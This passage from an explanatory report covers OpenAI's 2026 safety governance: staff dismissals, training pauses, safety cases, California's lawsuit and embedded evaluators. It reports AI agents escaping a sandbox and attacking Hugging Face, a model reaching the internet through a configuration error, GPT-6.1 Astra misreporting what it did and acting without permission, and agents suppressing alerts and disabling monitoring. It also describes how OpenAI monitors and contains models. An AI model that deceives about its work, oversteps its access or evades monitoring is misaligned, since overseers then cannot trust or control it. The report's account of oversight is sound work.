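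OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied wrongdoing, including any part in leaking concerns about how well the company could monitor Astra. Forlini (2026) reported the individual explanations in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

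OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. Both this and Korbak's account could be true, because the company may consider something he told METR a breach of its rules. OpenAI has not given specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was fair. Three dismissals barely change a headcount of 200, but they could have a larger effect on the remaining staff, particularly anyone whose job involves talking to outside investigators. The three dismissed employees wrote that colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

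They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. In November, the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors. One critic complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

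David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major releases, resigned in the same month as the dismissals, after more than three years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he described its safety culture as broken. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarised his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, while industries such as aviation and nuclear power build in several layers of protection beforehand.

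Robinson was criticising the approach that Altman and Brockman had defended when Superalignment closed, in which OpenAI uses its experience with each model to guide the next step. That approach works when early failures are small enough to learn from, but Robinson objected that a loss of control over an AI system might be too large. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI continued to strengthen its safety practices to address the risks it sees today.

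He also wrote that he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company moved too fast for this to be realistic. Chen had given the company's pace as his reason for bringing safety and research together.

Later that month, Madry returned to OpenAI, which he had left in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. When he announced his return, he wrote that AI progress had since entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that he would work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki wanted his help with questions about the pace of progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy.

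Madry's return gives safety work a second connection to the company's leadership. Superalignment had such a connection through Sutskever until the board crisis, and an alliance between Pachocki and Madry could help Jain's teams in the same way. But the announcements did not give Madry a formal title or make clear whether he would manage any safety staff or have a say in whether OpenAI releases a model.

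## Who could halt a model at OpenAI in 2026

Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, staff test the model, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, executives decide what to do, and a board committee oversees them. In August and September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training twice, restricted one model and withheld another. These decisions are the best available test of the rules, although the company has said little about who made them.

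### The formal chain

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the first step. Since the reorganisation of July and August 2026, the staff who run them have worked under Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. They report what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but the rules give them no veto.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews their findings. OpenAI set it up under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its members are company leaders from several departments, who recommend the level and type of safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board can reverse leadership's decision.

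The board does most of this work through its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, after closing Superalignment, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety practices. Altman was a member until that September, when it became an oversight committee led by Zico Kolter. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists the other members as Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman.

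Executives have to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and the committee can delay a release until they address its concerns. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported that it would exercise this power "alongside the full board", which leaves some doubt about whether its four members could act alone. The Italian site HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza “indipendente”* questioned the committee's independence because all its members also sat on OpenAI's main board.

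The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, set conditions for allowing the change. The committee remained part of the foundation's board, with the power to require safety measures, including halting a release. Kolter, who is not on the company's board, gained the right to attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives. In decisions about safety, the company's directors must consider its mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

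Kolter told O'Brien of the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The agreements also made those powers harder to remove, because OpenAI had promised two state officials that it would preserve them.

| Body | Created | Formal role | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | October 2023, as the Preparedness team | Test models and report the results | Cannot refuse a release |
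| Safety Advisory Group | December 2023 | Recommends safeguards | Executives can reject its advice |
| Company leadership | Existed already | Approves or rejects the recommendations | The board can reverse its decision |
| Safety and Security Committee | May 2024, independent since September 2024 | Oversees safety decisions and can halt a release | Relies heavily on what executives tell it |

Most of these powers concern releases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could create new ways of causing such harm, and also needs safeguards during development. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar protections, as The Decoder's *OpenAI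 updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out.

The Hugging Face attack showed the weakness of rules designed around releases. It involved experimental models that no customer was using, so a committee that can halt a launch had no obvious occasion to intervene. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

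### The August pause and GPT-6 Astra

On 18 August 2026, five weeks after the attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was strengthening its safeguards and preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that largest run went ahead on 28 August.

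OpenAI had strong evidence for this pause because its agents had already broken into someone else's systems. Stopping work after an attack takes less authority than stopping it because a test suggests one might happen. The company presented the pause as a company decision and did not say whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it.

OpenAI was also deciding what to do with GPT-6 Astra, its next large model. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI thus applied the rule about safeguards during development before it was sure of the rating.

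OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The short gap between the rating and the release is consistent with the framework, which requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model but does not prohibit its release. The staff who want to launch a model and the staff who test it may well disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate, and under the framework the executives decide.

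### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. A staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

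OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

This pause is better evidence of caution than the August one, because the known damage was slight and OpenAI stopped work on models that had not been involved. But the company was also under unusual pressure. Altman had publicly agreed eight days earlier that AI companies needed to control the pace of their work, and California opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack the same month. Carrying on as usual might have hurt OpenAI more than an 11-day pause.

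The quick alert also suggests that monitoring had improved since July. OpenAI ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had built the new monitors after studying that attack, so they may do less well against one that looks different.

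A week after the September incident, OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain about why the company cancelled the launch. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when doing so might be unsafe.

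OpenAI said that the September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra. The company still hoped to train Astra's underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

| Decision | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Evidence | Who is known to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | The Hugging Face attack | No named person or body |
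| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work below the new security standard, and general access to its full cyber abilities | Until the work met the standard. The access limits continued after release | Signs that the model had reached the Critical level | No named person or body |
| September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | No named person or body |
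| GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Indefinitely | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | No named person or body, though Jain explained the decision |

Of the four, the withheld release is closest to the case that worries safety researchers, in which a finished model looks profitable and the only evidence against it comes from tests. Withholding the model also hurt OpenAI commercially. Mowshowitz thought it left Anthropic, which had just released Claude Opus 5.5, in a strong position.

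Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product, so a company with no interest in safety might also have held it back. Similarly, in OpenAI's early years, RLHF was a safety method that also improved the product. A model that pleased its users but was dangerous to other people would be a harder test of whether OpenAI would hold a model back for safety reasons.

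Jain's role suggests that her staff's test results influenced the decision, but it doesn't show that she could have stopped the launch if Altman or Chen had wanted to go ahead. The Safety and Security Committee may have been involved in all four decisions, but nothing OpenAI announced at the time shows that it was. Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, and the events of 2026 don't show whether it has.

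### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI set out its new procedure on 18 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company divided a model's life into three stages and required a safety review before a model could move from one to the next:

1. **Research.** The company trains and tests the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. Staff are not yet sure how the model will behave, so they rely mainly on containment and monitoring. The most advanced models have no live internet access during training.
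2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work, which gives it access to more of the company's systems. Its alignment and the controls around it become more important, and OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools.
3. **External deployment.** People and organisations outside the company get access.

At each stage, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are strong enough for what the model can do and access. The company also directs teams of its strongest models to try to escape the sandbox or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

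The reviews draw on safety cases, which OpenAI now requires for training as well as releases. In a safety case, researchers have to explain why they expect no serious harm, so a weak test leaves a gap in their argument. Under ordinary testing, work continues unless somebody finds a danger, which means a rushed or badly designed test favours the people who want to proceed.

For example, a team that wants to train a model on computer tasks might argue that the model cannot reach the internet and that monitors would catch any attempt to do so. A reviewer can ask how often the monitors missed such attempts in trials, or what would happen if both protections failed together. If a case relied only on network restrictions, the September incident would have been an obvious objection for a reviewer to raise.

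According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI now requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, and its monitoring systems can have such a job stopped centrally. This makes the requirement enforceable, since researchers can't start a job first and argue about it later.

The procedure is less clear about who judges the argument. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" allows sensible delegation, because a small committee cannot read a safety case for every experiment, but it could also allow an executive to approve an important case without sending it to either body. OpenAI could remove the doubt by specifying which kinds of training run must go to the committee.

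OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. Any real review causes some delay, so the number of cases that reviewers reject, and what happens to those cases afterwards, would be more informative than the delay.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the period when it was pausing training on safety grounds. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that in September the company's security team, which suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the design of OpenAI's models, called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI fired all three a week later, probably before the end of the month. The dispute became public in October.

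The suspicion followed a 1 September article in The Information, which claimed that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", though he shared the worry that companies might race to build models nobody could monitor. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks.

Balesni had been working on the same problem, and in August he and several colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot see. He said he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Balesni said Greenblatt was the person investigators suspected of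 passing on the leak.

OpenAI says it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information and not for raising safety concerns. They deny sharing anything confidential outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on the app Signal. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. A company investigating a leak would still have some reason to object to them, because it cannot use deleted messages to prove a leak or clear anyone.

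Wang's case concerns an executive's email. She admits opening one sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so it's hard to tell what the company thinks she did wrong.

The three dismissed employees had no authority to stop anything and could only try to persuade executives, directors and outside investigators. Korbak had argued internally that METR needed more access for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI still put Korbak on the team working with METR, which counts against the idea that it punished him simply for disagreeing.

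Whichever account is right, the board may learn less about problems if employees become afraid to talk to outside investigators. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules for such conversations. These would also help OpenAI, since anyone who broke them couldn't claim ignorance.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the state's agreement with OpenAI a year earlier, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that the suit names OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee.

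Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. He says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. In the complaint, he argues that this conduct created a public nuisance and broke California's law against unfair business practices.

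Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, though the incidents probably vary widely in seriousness. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by responding to subpoenas mostly with public documents and redacted messages.

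In one allegation, Bonta cites OpenAI's report, in early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If one of the new safety cases relies on monitoring, it can be no stronger than the evidence that the model cannot do this.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and correct its models' behaviour, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. Anthropic's disclosures that summer support his point that the problem is common, but that would not excuse OpenAI if its own precautions were inadequate.

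Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, the court could impose conditions on how OpenAI trains and tests its models. OpenAI's executives could not reject a court order as they can a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group.

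### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal models and systems. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic committed to an embedded evaluator programme, Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

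METR investigated the Hugging Face attack separately. Its team of three initially had two days on site and eventually had six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. With more time, people could have checked more of the records themselves.

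Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. METR's staff get office space, hardware and access to internal tools and systems. Anthropic has told employees to share information with them, with exceptions that include the design of its models, which the company said had a high risk of leaking. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which raised concern in the field about how close companies were to automating that work. The relationship with Anthropic therefore did not prevent METR from publishing on an uncomfortable subject.

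OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, three of them to assess particular safety questions and one, Goodfire, to work mainly with OpenAI's researchers:

| Organisation | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and approved employees |
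| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |
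| Goodfire | Use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs | Researchers inside OpenAI, with what Goodfire calls "deep access" to models and systems |

The publication terms give the assessors some protection. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof, and it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm.

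Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms, except that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack involved experimental models of this kind. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, is accepting no payment, and will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

Goodfire's position is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thought Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looked much like contract work. Such work may help make models safer, but it is not much of a check on the company.

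Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. She suggested to the American broadcaster NPR that an employee who had no Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly feel like an employee. If someone who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes a worried employee unlikely to come forward.

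Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

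OpenAI replied that there were no agreed standards for embedded assessments, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme also supports the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and feared that the company was backing away from that pledge.

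Some of the restrictions are normal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to internal models and then approved which private information it could disclose. A company has good reason to check the people it lets into its systems. Assessors can still publish unfavourable conclusions and complain about what they were refused, so Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, went too far in suggesting that the work is not independent at all if the company has the final say over access. But the terms do not match what Altman promised.

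Mowshowitz's more serious objection was that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They cover models, tests and monitors. An assessor could rate a test excellent without learning whether executives ignored its result. OpenAI and Transluce plan to address part of this in a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

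No assessor can stop a training run or a launch, but the Safety and Security Committee can, and Transluce has the most direct connection to it. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and may raise concerns with it directly. The committee would then have evidence about OpenAI's tests that did not come from the executives whose decisions it oversees.

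## Safety staff and compute compared across companies, and the rules that now ask for them

OpenAI's figure of 200 safety staff covers everything from misuse investigations to alignment research, while Google DeepMind's 30 to 50 covers a single research team, so they can't be used to judge which company does more. A fair comparison requires asking every company the same question, and the main attempt to do so is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

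### The AI Safety Index

The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence included a count of each company's papers on technical safety:

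| Company | Overall grade | Answered survey | Papers in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Z.ai | D- | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | No | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | F | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
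| DeepSeek | F | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. It told them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" people on a team that builds safety classifiers and prevents jailbreaks, a figure that covers no long-term alignment research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams and Meta named two, all without sizes. The published responses include no answer from Google DeepMind. The survey's questions about safety practices and teams did not cover compute.

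Mistral, a French company, told AFP that the Index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify, and a company has less control over a model that runs on someone else's computer. The objection is therefore reasonable for some criteria, but it doesn't explain why Mistral could not say how many people work on safety. Z.ai, which also releases open models, did answer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

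The grades are a poor substitute for the missing numbers. Reviewers could weight the evidence as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. One of the 37 indicators was whether a company answered the survey, so not answering counted directly against it. Another was whether it had endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company that disagreed with that policy could lose marks regardless of how many safety researchers it employed.

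### Counting papers and people

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list of papers up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it to May 2026 and added companies he had not covered. The list includes work on interpretability, supervision of advanced models and evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but leaves out model cards and papers on hallucinations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers, about 90 percent.

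The number of safety papers a company publishes does not closely follow the size of its safety staff. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and the summer of 2024, but the company's output of safety papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025. This may be partly because the team has not published some of its newer work.

OpenAI's count rose to 12 papers in 2024, the year it closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Some of those papers probably reported work that people had finished before they left, so the 2025 count of nine, a moderate decline, is a better measure of the research capacity that remained. The count also treats a short technical note the same as a two-year project, so it cannot show whether OpenAI replaced ambitious research with easier work.

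Estimates for the whole field depend just as much on definitions. Stephen McAleese's 2025 analysis of the field's growth listed organisations that work on AI safety and added up their estimated staff. He estimated that about 600 people did technical work and 500 did policy and other nontechnical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If all of OpenAI's 200 safety staff did technical work, they would make up a third of the world's technical total. McAleese almost certainly counted a much narrower group at OpenAI than Kolter did.

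The table below collects the more useful company figures. A blank means that the source gives no number.

| Company | Date | Safety staff | Total staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2022 | About 30, alignment research | About 300 | Hilton |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | About 200, all safety work | | Kolter's testimony |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50, AGI safety team | | Shah and colleagues |
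| Anthropic | Late 2025 | About 24, on two of its teams | More than 2,000 | Press reports |
| Z.ai | 2026 | 10 or more, product safety | | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | 2026 | | | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | 2026 | | | Future of Life Institute |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | 2026 | | | Future of Life Institute |

Only the oldest row has both a fairly complete count of alignment researchers and a company total, and that row comes from an employee's estimate made before ChatGPT existed. There isn't enough data on compute to fill a table. The best figure for the compute a safety team actually received is still the 1 to 2 percent that former insiders reported for Superalignment.

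The money companies give to outside researchers is easier to compare. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. Even the larger sums are small compared with the companies' own budgets. OpenAI's donation equals about 0.15 percent of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimated it spent on research and development compute in 2024.

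### xAI

xAI, Musk's AI company, had a safety team until early 2026. Norman Mu, one of its leaders, wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced the company's first risk management framework and its first model cards. Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left in February, a day after another cofounder, Tony Wu. Fortune (2026) reported that at least six other researchers had gone within a few weeks.

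Former employees blamed some of the departures on xAI's attitude to safety. "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," one told The Verge, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The same person said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had pushed for a less restricted model. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* cites a former employee who said xAI had let the safety team go and kept little or no review of its models. The former employee thought losing the team was partly why xAI's chatbot, Grok, had turned towards sexual content.

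Musk gave a different explanation, saying that some people had to leave in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution". His new structure had four areas: the main Grok model and its voice version, coding, images and video, and Macrohard, a project meant to imitate the work of whole companies. Safety was not one of the four, though safety staff could still have worked within them. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By the end of that month, all 11 of the cofounders he had recruited had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

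The former employees are anonymous, and the two accounts may rely on the same people. The Future of Life Institute also found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, but this partly reflects the company's failure to answer its survey. xAI probably lost most of its safety team, though a few people may still do safety work. If so, the outcome was worse for safety research than OpenAI's reorganisations, after which many members at least stayed at the company on other teams.

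The August 2025 version of Mu's framework was still xAI's current one in June 2026, although his team no longer existed. It sets numerical thresholds for a few risks, which reviewers for the Index wanted other companies to adopt, and describes fully shutting down a system if necessary. But it names no person or committee with the authority to order a shutdown, and no oversight body. The reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of others, including minors.

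### Meta

Meta has rebuilt some of its safety work since it broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023. Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that Meta was still among the companies with the worst grades on existential safety in December 2025. By July 2026 it had risen from sixth place overall to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

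In its survey response, Meta named an AI security team and a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment. The second team is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's most advanced models. Meta did not give the size of either team, so it isn't clear whether the company has more safety staff than before 2023 or has only reorganised them.

Meta also published a new safety framework in April 2026, which covers loss of control over AI for the first time. Meta promises a public report on the risks of each new frontier model. For models it uses internally, it promises to assess catastrophic risks and send summaries to the authorities where appropriate. Employees can report violations anonymously to recipients who include the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk.

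The same document weakened Meta's firmest commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute:

| Danger level | Previous framework | April 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

Anthropic had made a similar trade two months earlier. More reporting helps outsiders see what a company is doing, but the new rule gives Meta's safety staff less to cite if they want a project stopped. They must now persuade someone that the mitigations are inadequate, as well as show that a model has reached the critical level, which was all the old rule required. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework does not specify what power it has over development or release.

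Meta told the institute that it had put most of its framework into practice. The reviewers judged its written whistleblower policy reasonable, but lowered its grade because it had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. OpenAI had largely given up enforcing such clauses in 2024.

### A third of the budget

In October 2023, the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it with more than twenty colleagues. The two had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. A revised version of the paper, published in the journal Science in May 2024, included an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were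 about safety.

Anca Dragan co-wrote the paper and a few months later was leading Google DeepMind's safety organisation. The laboratory has not published the share it spends on safety. Three other co-authors, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger and Stuart Russell, graded companies for the AI Safety Index.

A third of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 is about $1.7 billion. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was potentially worth a little over $1 billion, spread over four years.

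The strongest reason to require a minimum level of safety spending is competition. A company that spends a third of its research money on safety will probably fall behind a rival that spends 3 percent, so neither wants to be the first to spend more. If both must spend a third, the requirement doesn't put either at a disadvantage to the other. A percentage of the current budget also grows with the company, unlike the fixed amount OpenAI pledged in 2023. With a guaranteed budget, OpenAI's Superalignment team would not have had to repeatedly ask executives for extra compute and be refused.

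The usual objection is that a company can reach the target by relabelling work it already does. Hilton estimated that in 2022 alignment researchers made up 21 percent of the OpenAI research staff he counted, and that alignment and policy researchers together made up 31 percent. OpenAI could defensibly have claimed to be almost at one third without hiring anyone, because the proposal covers ethical use as well as safety. The company later widened its compute pledge in a similar way.

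A Chinese tax policy offers some evidence of how companies respond to such a threshold. It gave large tax cuts to firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on research and development. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (American Economic Review, 2021) estimated that 24 percent of the research spending these firms reported was relabelled expenses, but the policy still increased genuine research. A safety floor might similarly lead to a good deal of relabelling and some real growth, although AI safety is harder to define than research in general.

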